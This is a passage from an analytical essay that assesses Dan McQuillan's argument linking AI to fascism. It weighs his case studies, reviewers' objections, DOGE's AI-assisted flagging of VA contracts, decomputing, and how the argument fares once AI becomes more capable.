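On ResearchPod, McQuillan describes how this could work with abortion. The American retailer Target learned to identify pregnant customers from purchases such as lotion and cotton buds. In 2022 the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision allowed states to ban abortion. McQuillan points out that the same kind of inference could now make a woman a suspect if her pregnancy did not come to term, and that Uber's records might show whether a driver had taken her across a state line. He adds that the inference does not have to be accurate, because once officials act on the category, it has consequences for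 everyone in it. In a Polish zone, a straight man whom the model wrongly flagged as gay could face the same treatment as a gay man it flagged correctly.

This is a useful addition to the argument because it identifies something AI could do for a far-right policy that a council could hardly do with paper files. But the enforcement is imaginary, and the resolutions did not last. Polish courts annulled several of them, the European Union used its funding to put pressure on councils, and the last council withdrew its resolution in 2025. That took about six years, a long time for the people the resolutions targeted, but it was still a success for the kind of liberal institution McQuillan expects to fail. McQuillan also hesitated to call Poland fascist. When he listed governments with "fascistic elements" on ResearchPod, he named Hungary and then said "Poland maybe".

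### Which cases involve machine learning?

McQuillan admits that some of his case studies are only "precursor algorithmic systems", which play a role in automated decisions without using machine learning. He includes them because he wants people to stop the most dangerous uses of AI before they arrive. His main cases from the book, the adapted article and the podcast divide roughly as follows.

| Case | What sorts people | Machine learning? |
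|---|---|---|
| NarxCare | A risk score from medical and other records | Yes |
| Airbnb's "trait analyzer" | A score for each booking, based partly on the guest's associates | Yes, according to the patent |
| Cameras in Amazon delivery vans | Software that rates driving and affects bonuses | Yes |
| ShotSpotter | Software that detects gunshots, then a human analyst | Partly |
| The no-fly list | Officials' stated suspicions | No evidence of it |
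| British Covid-19 guidelines | A written rule about frailty | No |
| Polish "LGBT-free zones" | Council resolutions | Only in McQuillan's scenario |

The cameras in Amazon's vans show how trivial the immediate harm can be. McQuillan says that if another car cuts in front of the van, the software may record the Amazon driver for following too closely, and the driver then loses part of a bonus and finds it hard to appeal.

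The table poses a problem for McQuillan because the cases that clearly involve machine learning concern painkillers, holiday bookings and delivery bonuses, and have little to do with ethnic nationalism. The Polish case is closely tied to ethnic nationalism but involves no machine learning. Machine learning and ethnic nationalism are most likely to occur together in border control, and McQuillan says that European security systems are increasingly adopting machine learning. A detailed study of one of those systems would have supported his argument better than several of the cases he chose.

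### "Tenuous", or only familiar?

Reviewers noticed the same gap. Stürmer and Carrigan, in a 2023 review for the London School of Economics, share many of McQuillan's concerns but find the link between fascism and AI specifically "more tenuous". They think he rarely goes beyond the anti-fascist critique of bureaucracy made by twentieth-century writers. McQuillan's answers here were not direct replies to reviewers. The introduction came before all the reviews, and the two 2023 interviews came before most of them.

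McQuillan would concede much of this. In the book's introduction he calls AI "supercharged bureaucracy", and in Computer Weekly's *AI interview* (2023) he describes his approach as one of "radical continuity". That leaves open what AI adds to existing bureaucracy.

AI differs from the old bureaucracy in at least two ways that matter. First, a clerk can refuse only the people a rule describes, and it is hard to imagine a legislature writing a rule that penalises patients for having been sexually abused. NarxCare arrived at something similar without anyone having to defend it. Second, a model lends authority to prejudice. Andrus and tang point out that AI finds correlations without saying why they exist, so far-right groups can supply their own explanation and present it as science. But both differences would help any government that wanted to exclude people, and most such governments are not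 fascist.

Stürmer and Carrigan find a more original idea in a single sentence of the book, where McQuillan writes that AI amplifies social contradictions that fascism "will claim to solve". On this reading, AI could help fascism without resembling it. An automated welfare system could make people poorer and angrier, and a fascist party could then offer them somebody to blame. Researchers could test this by checking whether far-right parties gain votes where governments automate welfare. The reviewers are right that McQuillan leaves the idea undeveloped, which is a pity, because it doesn't require him to find fascism in the mathematics.

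Selkälä's *Healthily futile* (2022) is harsher. It objects to McQuillan's "nightmarish visions of Big Brother", says a critique should not depend on a caricature of AI, and concludes that the book is more a manifesto than a theory. McQuillan could accept the word "manifesto", since he tells readers on the first page that he hopes to persuade them to resist.

The charge of caricature is more serious, and some of his interviews support it. On Tech Won't Save Us he said that the benefits of AI were "all speculative" and that hopes of it improving society were fantasies. That is hard to reconcile with his own 2017 example of a classifier that helps a hospital recognise malignant tumours. His best defence is that the book is about statistical optimisation as a solution to social problems, where he can point to many real harms. But then he has no grounds for the much broader conclusion he gave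 Computer Weekly, that he would "basically write off AI as we currently know it".

### Older structures of power

Nathan Schneider (2024), reviewing the book for an academic journal, agrees that people should look past chatbots to overpoliced streets, drone-patrolled borders and corporate credit scores. He concludes that the real enemy there "is not a new technology" but the much older structures of power and violence that use it.

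McQuillan partly agrees with Schneider. He told Tech Won't Save Us that reactionary politics would be happening even without AI, and he wants to change the conditions that produced AI as well as AI itself. But he disagrees with Schneider about whether the tool makes a difference. He says technologies "make certain things easier and certain things harder", so an old structure with a new tool may do things it could not do before.

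How much easier AI makes this seems to vary from case to case. The Chicago police could have produced their first heat list from a table of arrests, and the Polish councils needed only a vote. But NarxCare assesses every patient's records while the patient waits at the pharmacy counter, which no team of clerks could do. McQuillan's argument is more convincing than Schneider's for systems like NarxCare, but less convincing for simpler ones.

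Schneider also doubts the remedy. He calls the recent record of the assemblies McQuillan favours "tragically meager", and notes that the nearest thing to a major victory over corporate AI, the Writers Guild of America strike, came from an old-fashioned trade union. McQuillan's example of the Lucas Plan, which management rejected, does little to reassure him.

### Can the law help?

Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024) admires the book and calls it almost encyclopedic, but rejects its dismissal of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. His example is Threads, a social network that Meta had not launched in the EU when he was writing. He attributes the delay largely to fear of lawsuits from noyb, a group that brings privacy cases, and he thinks such lawsuits are a form of the collective action McQuillan wants.

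The example is weaker than it looked because European law only delayed Threads, which Meta launched in the EU in December 2023, about five months later than elsewhere. It also concerns the data a company may collect, while McQuillan objects to the predictions institutions make. The notes to his appearance on Tech Won't Save Us mention a better example, a racist algorithm for handling visa applications that Britain had to scrap. The government dropped it in 2020 after campaigners sued.

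In the Computer Weekly interview, McQuillan argues that people should not rely on the state, because liberal government is continuous with fascism. He points out that the Nazis took inspiration from American segregation laws, that Spain and Britain built concentration camps in their colonies, and that the Nazis came to power by electoral means. He says the greatest danger comes from people who think of themselves as responsible citizens. Regulators are part of the government, and he expects future governments to be more fascistic than present ones.

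The history is a good reason not to be complacent about liberal states, but it does not show that they tend to become fascist. The United States had segregation laws and Britain had colonial camps, yet neither became a fascist state in the 1930s. McQuillan's own account of fascism, in which frightened elites choose it during a crisis, is a better guide to why Germany did. If elites have to choose fascism, then courts and elections that make that choice harder are worth defending.

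His argument about timing is stronger. He told Tech Won't Save Us that anti-fascists do not wait for fascism to arrive before opposing it, because, as he put it to Computer Weekly, "by then it's far too late". He also worries that a country that stops training doctors because it relies on AI could not easily reverse that decision. In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, McQuillan later described the whole 2022 book as an attempt to pre-empt a convergence of far-right politics and the tech sector.

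This is a sensible precaution for any technology of control that is hard to remove. The same precaution would apply to a national identity register, which needs no machine learning, so it cannot show that AI is especially suited to fascism. It also favours early regulation, because a law a liberal government passes now may be easier to enforce than one its opponents demand later.

### A test from China

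Economists have tested a related claim, that AI and authoritarian governments strengthen each other. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied facial recognition in China. They combined news records of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest with a database of almost three million government procurement contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their areas.

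It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because the places that buy it also have the most unrest. The economists got round this by using the weather, since people are more likely to protest when conditions are good. They found that good weather led to less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than elsewhere. The companies also gained, producing about 50% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract, including products for commercial customers.

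This is a feedback loop of the kind McQuillan calls resonance, and the evidence for it is stronger than any in his book. Unrest led to purchases, the purchases helped to suppress unrest, and the money paid for further innovation. However, the data on unrest come from news reports, so if officials in heavily monitored places were also better at keeping protests out of the news, the effect on protest itself would be smaller than it seems.

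The study cannot show much about fascism. China was an authoritarian state long before it had facial recognition, so the results cannot show whether AI can push a democracy in that direction. The economists measured the control of protest and did not examine ethnic nationalism or the ranking of people as worthy and unworthy. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a follow-up by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. That fits McQuillan's account of governments turning to AI in a crisis, although a government that buys cameras to contain protests may have no interest in national rebirth.

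## From 2023 to 2026: generative AI, DOGE and decomputing

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after *Resisting AI* came out. The book is mostly about systems that sort people rather than generate text, but McQuillan (2023) treated ChatGPT as a continuation of them in an essay for his publisher's website, calling it a "bullshit generator" and a means of amplifying austerity. He has since applied his argument to the British government's plans for AI and the Trump administration's spending cuts.

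### Does the argument carry over to language models?

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained to predict words. During training it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a passage. The penalty depends on the probability it gave to the word that actually came next:

$$\text{penalty} = -\log p(\text{actual next word})$$

If the passage is "The cat sat on the mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7. If it gave "mat" only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The penalty is calculated the same way as in the tumour example, but with tens of thousands of classes instead of two, so an LLM is mathematically closer to a classifier than it looks.

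McQuillan's main objection is that a model trained this way "has no idea about anything at all" and produces whatever sounds plausible. He concludes that it becomes more harmful as it improves, because the remaining errors are harder to spot. That depends on how many errors remain. If a model makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 answers and readers miss a quarter of them, 50 get through. If a better model makes only 20 and readers miss three quarters of them, 15 get through. McQuillan could still be right if people asked the better model ten times as many questions, or trusted it with decisions they would never have given the older one.

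The essay also discusses labour. Outsourced workers in Kenya earned $2 an hour for tagging obscene material so that ChatGPT would produce less of it. McQuillan also expects employers to use LLMs to make jobs less secure, even where the software cannot do the work. These worries are reasonable, but they have little to do with how the model computes.

His earlier argument about the objective function applies less well to LLMs. The fraud detector's builders had to choose fraud as its target, and the model could do nothing else. Training a model to predict the next word involves no comparable choice about who deserves a benefit. An LLM also need not hide the conditions that claimants share. Its training text includes a great deal about poverty, so if a department asked it why claimants cheat, the answer might be that benefits don't cover the rent, an explanation the logistic regression could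 never produce.

But if the department gave the LLM 10,000 claimants' files and asked which people to investigate, it would get a ranking much like the old one. The political choice has moved from the training to the prompt, the instructions a user or programmer writes for the model. This makes it harder to locate a far-right tendency in the mathematics, and it makes sorting much easier, since anyone can now create a classifier by typing a sentence.

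### How Labour's AI plan is supposed to help the far right

In January 2025 Britain's Labour government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which called for far more computing power and more public money for the industry. McQuillan responded in *Labour's AI Action Plan* (McQuillan, 2025), which calls the plan a gift to the far right.

His argument starts from Labour's need for economic growth. The party does not want to challenge the free-market settlement it inherited from Margaret Thatcher, and AI is visibly growing. A tenth of the £63 billion promised at the government's investment summit was for data centres. AI also gives Labour something transformative to believe in now that it has given up on socialism. But McQuillan thinks schools and hospitals need more staff and sound buildings, which AI cannot supply. Services therefore get worse, and control over them passes to the few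 companies that can afford to build the largest models.

Meanwhile the government treats growth as a national mission in which nobody may be "idle", even people who are disabled or in mental distress. AI helps it pick out people who are not contributing. The far right then benefits from public anger at failing services, and the sorting has already identified groups to blame.

This develops an idea that Stürmer and Carrigan found undeveloped in the book, that AI worsens problems which fascism then claims to solve. As evidence that AI worsens these problems, McQuillan cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of welfare fraud, and a Dutch algorithm that did the same to families receiving child benefits. Robodebt is an awkward example of AI because it averaged people's yearly incomes and used no machine learning.

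The claim that bad automation leads to far-right votes is the weakest part of the argument. The far-right Party for Freedom came first in the Dutch election of 2023, but Australians had replaced a conservative government with a Labor one in 2022. Two elections are too few to test the claim, and voters in both countries had many other issues to consider.

Electricity is a more concrete route to resentment. McQuillan says the Greater London Authority had to temporarily halt new housing in West London because data centres were using the available grid supply. The plan's "AI Growth Zones", which would give developers land and power, are meant for post-industrial areas, and he says those regions have already seen anti-immigrant violence. A far-right candidate could plausibly campaign there on who gets the housing and electricity.

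McQuillan also links AI to authoritarian politics through the beliefs of the people who build it. He connects the hope for artificial general intelligence with longtermism, the view that the interests of the far future matter enormously, and with neoreaction, whose followers think democracy has failed and want companies to govern like monarchies. He says neoreactionary ideas like those associated with the investor Peter Thiel merged with Donald Trump's movement before the 2024 election. He also traces Britain's AI Safety Institute to a belief in general intelligence, which he in turn traces to eugenics.

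The connection with Trump's movement is relevant to who controls the industry. The rest groups together people who disagree about a great deal. Someone who worries that an AI model will help a terrorist make a bioweapon doesn't necessarily rank human beings by intelligence. McQuillan also still has to show how a company founder's beliefs affect the software a British hospital buys.

### DOGE and the "munchable" contracts

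McQuillan's main recent example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk ran at the start of Trump's second term. In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, he describes its work as a "cyberattack from within". Hackers use "privilege escalation" to gain more access to a system than they should have, whereas DOGE's staff got access to personnel and payment systems by order. Because the state had centralised and digitised its records, a few young programmers could then do enormous damage.

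This argument is more about centralised records than AI. DOGE used AI when it had to decide what to cut. An executive order of February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had at least 76,000.

ProPublica (2025) obtained the code that DOGE used for the job. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, started on 17 March and wrote the first version the next day with AI's help. The program ran each contract through one of OpenAI's models twice, first to extract basic facts such as the contract's value, and then to decide whether it was "munchable", meaning a candidate for cancellation. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

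The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could process more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA had already paid for. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were in public databases.

The model's judgments were no better. Lavingia told it to spare "direct patient care" without explaining what hospitals need to provide it, so it flagged contracts for the VA's internet service. It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. It had failed to extract any information from that contract and recorded every field as "not found", then flagged it on the grounds that there was no evidence of clinical support.

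### Who decided on the cuts?

The cuts started before the tool existed. *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), which summarises a review by the VA's Inspector General, reports that on 21 February 2025 officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions (whole contracts or individual orders under them). When some offices missed the deadline, DOGE representatives and VA advisers ordered the terminations to go ahead. On 5 March, twelve days before Lavingia started, VA (2025) announced the cancellation of 585 contracts.

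The criteria also predated the tool. Fierce Healthcare's *VA terminates 585 'non-mission-critical or duplicative' contracts* reported that the VA had spared contracts that directly supported veterans or that covered work it could not do itself. In his prompt, Lavingia asked the model to apply almost the same two criteria.

People made the same kind of mistakes as the model. The VA told Congress that one contract action was worth more than $21 billion, when it was worth about $74 million. Oliverio (2026) notes in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* that the VA first valued the cancelled contracts at $120.9 billion, while the Inspector General found a total of $1.1 billion.

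Officials also did not simply carry out the model's recommendations. The Inspector General counted 435 terminated contracts. These may not be the same contracts the tool flagged, but even if it had flagged all 435, more than three-quarters of the contracts on its list would not have been terminated. By June 2025 ProPublica had identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, but this does not show that the VA cancelled them because the tool had flagged them. Lavingia said that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review", though VA employees said they could not even see who made the final decision.

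So this looks like a political decision for which AI quickly produced a very bad first draft. But using AI made a difference, because a clerk with an empty file would have had to ask for the contract or admit to guessing, while the model treated missing information as a reason to cancel. DOGE's staff encouraged this. ProPublica found that they corrected the prompt for past errors only when the model had flagged too few contracts.

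McQuillan agrees with much of this. He says DOGE had already decided what to destroy and used AI partly as a "smokescreen", so that wrecking a system would look like upgrading it. He thinks the collapse of the neoliberal order, not technology, is driving events. Yet he ends the same article by calling the technologies of the far right "innately anti-worker, anti-democratic, and racially supremacist". That claim is much stronger than the one in his book, where he denied any deterministic link. The VA case does not support it, because the same model, given a different prompt, could have searched for contracts that hospitals cannot do without.

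The case is also weak evidence of fascism in Griffin's sense. McQuillan quotes the part of the prompt that marked contracts for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as "munchable", which is the closest the case comes to far-right politics, but the tool flagged very few contracts for that reason. The tool also sorted contracts rather than people, and McQuillan's original worry was about sorting people. His other DOGE example, using AI to judge from employees' five-point emails who was surplus, is closer to that worry.

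His claim that DOGE smashed constitutional checks "more-or-less overnight" also needs qualifying. Heckman (2026) reports in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* that the VA's contract terminations were rushed but generally followed the legal requirements. They therefore look more like the "perfectly legal injustices" McQuillan wrote about in 2019 than like a state of exception.

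Others now use similar language. In *Technofascism*, Coeckelbergh (2026) argues that AI and other digital technologies have introduced forms of control, organisation and ideology that strikingly resemble historical fascism. This argument gives technology a larger causal role than McQuillan's account of DOGE does. It also relies on resemblances to the past, which McQuillan tried to avoid by adopting Griffin's definition.

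### Decomputing

McQuillan proposes "decomputing" in response. In June 2024, HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI* (2024) quoted him describing it as a way to resist data centres. By 2025 he was using the word to mean refusing the largest computing facilities, reducing automation and building alternatives that communities control.

The main reason is scale. Companies improve AI by using more data and computing power, which requires bigger data centres. McQuillan cites a proposal by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, for sites drawing five gigawatts, about as much as five nuclear reactors produce. He expects these sites to compete with everyone else for electricity and water when either runs short. He also thinks large institutions, like AI, make decisions far from the people affected, which makes those decisions easy to hand over to AI. Residents who stop a data centre through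 their own assembly would challenge the scale of both AI and institutions.

*AI Infrastructures, Total Mobilisation and Decomputing* (McQuillan, 2025) takes the term "total mobilisation" from Ernst Jünger, a German nationalist writer who fought in the First World War. Jünger used it to describe how modern war draws a whole society's people and resources into a single effort. McQuillan uses it to explain why governments and investors put so much into a technology that he thinks works badly, and why Silicon Valley's ideas overlap with those of the far right. In a talk that July, *Decomputing as Resistance* (McQuillan, 2025), he called total mobilisation the "authoritarian consequence" of scale.

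The comparison highlights how much a government may be willing to sacrifice for AI. But democracies also mobilised almost everything they had against Nazi Germany, so total mobilisation is not by itself a sign of fascism.

Decomputing borrows from degrowth, a movement that wants rich economies to use less energy and material and to stop organising life around growth. It also borrows from the social critic Ivan Illich, who called a tool "convivial" if people could use it freely for their own purposes without becoming dependent on experts or large institutions. Illich proposed "counterfoil research" to detect early signs that a tool was becoming destructive and to design better tools. Andrea Vetter later turned his idea into questions that anyone can ask about a technology, such as how it affects relations between people. McQuillan wants people's councils to ask these questions. His model of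 a convivial alternative is the occupied GKN factory in Italy, where workers have moved from making lorry axles to making cargo bikes and solar panels.

The environmental case for decomputing doesn't need a theory of fascism. But decomputing has a serious gap as a remedy for the harms in McQuillan's earlier work, because the classifiers he first worried about need very little computing power. Chicago's first heat list used two counts of arrest links, and a laptop could run the invented fraud detector. Even DOGE relied on an old, cheap model that the VA could already use. A country could refuse every new data centre and still rank its welfare claimants. Illich's test is more useful here, because a council could apply it to a small model just as well as to a large one.

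### Does digital sovereignty help the far right?

Many European politicians want their own computing infrastructure so that an American president cannot cut them off. *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (McQuillan, 2026) argues that this liberal push for digital sovereignty "plays into the hands of emerging technofascism". McQuillan gives evidence for this in his article on DOGE, where he writes that the far-right bloc was happy to back plans for "European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure" because they suited its nationalism.

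The phrase matches the title of a 2025 European Parliament report. An anonymous reader disputed McQuillan's interpretation in a comment below the article. The report did have a far-right rapporteur, the member who steers a text through Parliament. But according to the reader, the other groups formed a coalition and voted out everything the rapporteur had contributed, even the uncontroversial parts. If that is right, the far right failed to shape the report, and digital sovereignty had support across the parties. An unsigned comment is little evidence, but McQuillan's argument would be weak even without it. Parties often support the same policy for different reasons, and the far right's approval of a policy does not show that the far right will benefit from it.

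McQuillan is more convincing when he says sovereignty leaves the original problems in place. A welfare department that ranks claimants with a French model treats them much the same as one that uses an American model. But sovereignty does address the real danger that a hostile foreign government could switch the system off.

### What if AI is competent?

McQuillan denies that AI understands anything. He wrote in 2023 that it has no idea what it is talking about, and in 2025 that an LLM "literally understands nothing". In his article on the Labour plan, he dismissed predictions that AI systems would reason, plan and act for themselves as already "dated and discredited".

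On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports the result in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The proof implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. According to Aaronson, OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. He also reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

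McQuillan's argument depends on the practical claim that AI's output is plausible guesswork which fails when a task requires understanding. That claim is now false for at least some very hard tasks, even if philosophers can still argue about whether a system that does them understands mathematics. The result does not show that AI can judge which contracts a hospital needs, since a decision to cancel the maintenance of a ceiling lift can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof.

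Some of McQuillan's argument depends on AI working badly. His "bullshit generator" claim clearly does. So does his case against the Labour plan, because public services have to get worse for the far right to benefit from people's anger about them. If AI shortened hospital waiting lists, that anger might not arise. But AI good enough to do that could also replace many workers outright, and McQuillan's prediction of insecure jobs might be too mild.

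The argument about ranking does not depend on AI failing. The fraud detector that made no errors still did nothing for the underpaid claimants. Data centres use electricity whether or not their output is good. More capable models would also give institutions more reason to depend on the few companies that can build them, which would strengthen McQuillan's worry about private control.

The VA case shows how a more capable model could make matters worse. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages of a contract are very unlikely to mention DEI, which would explain why the tool flagged so few contracts for it. A better model that read every contract to the end would have spared the ceiling lifts and the internet service, but it would probably also have found the DEI contracts.
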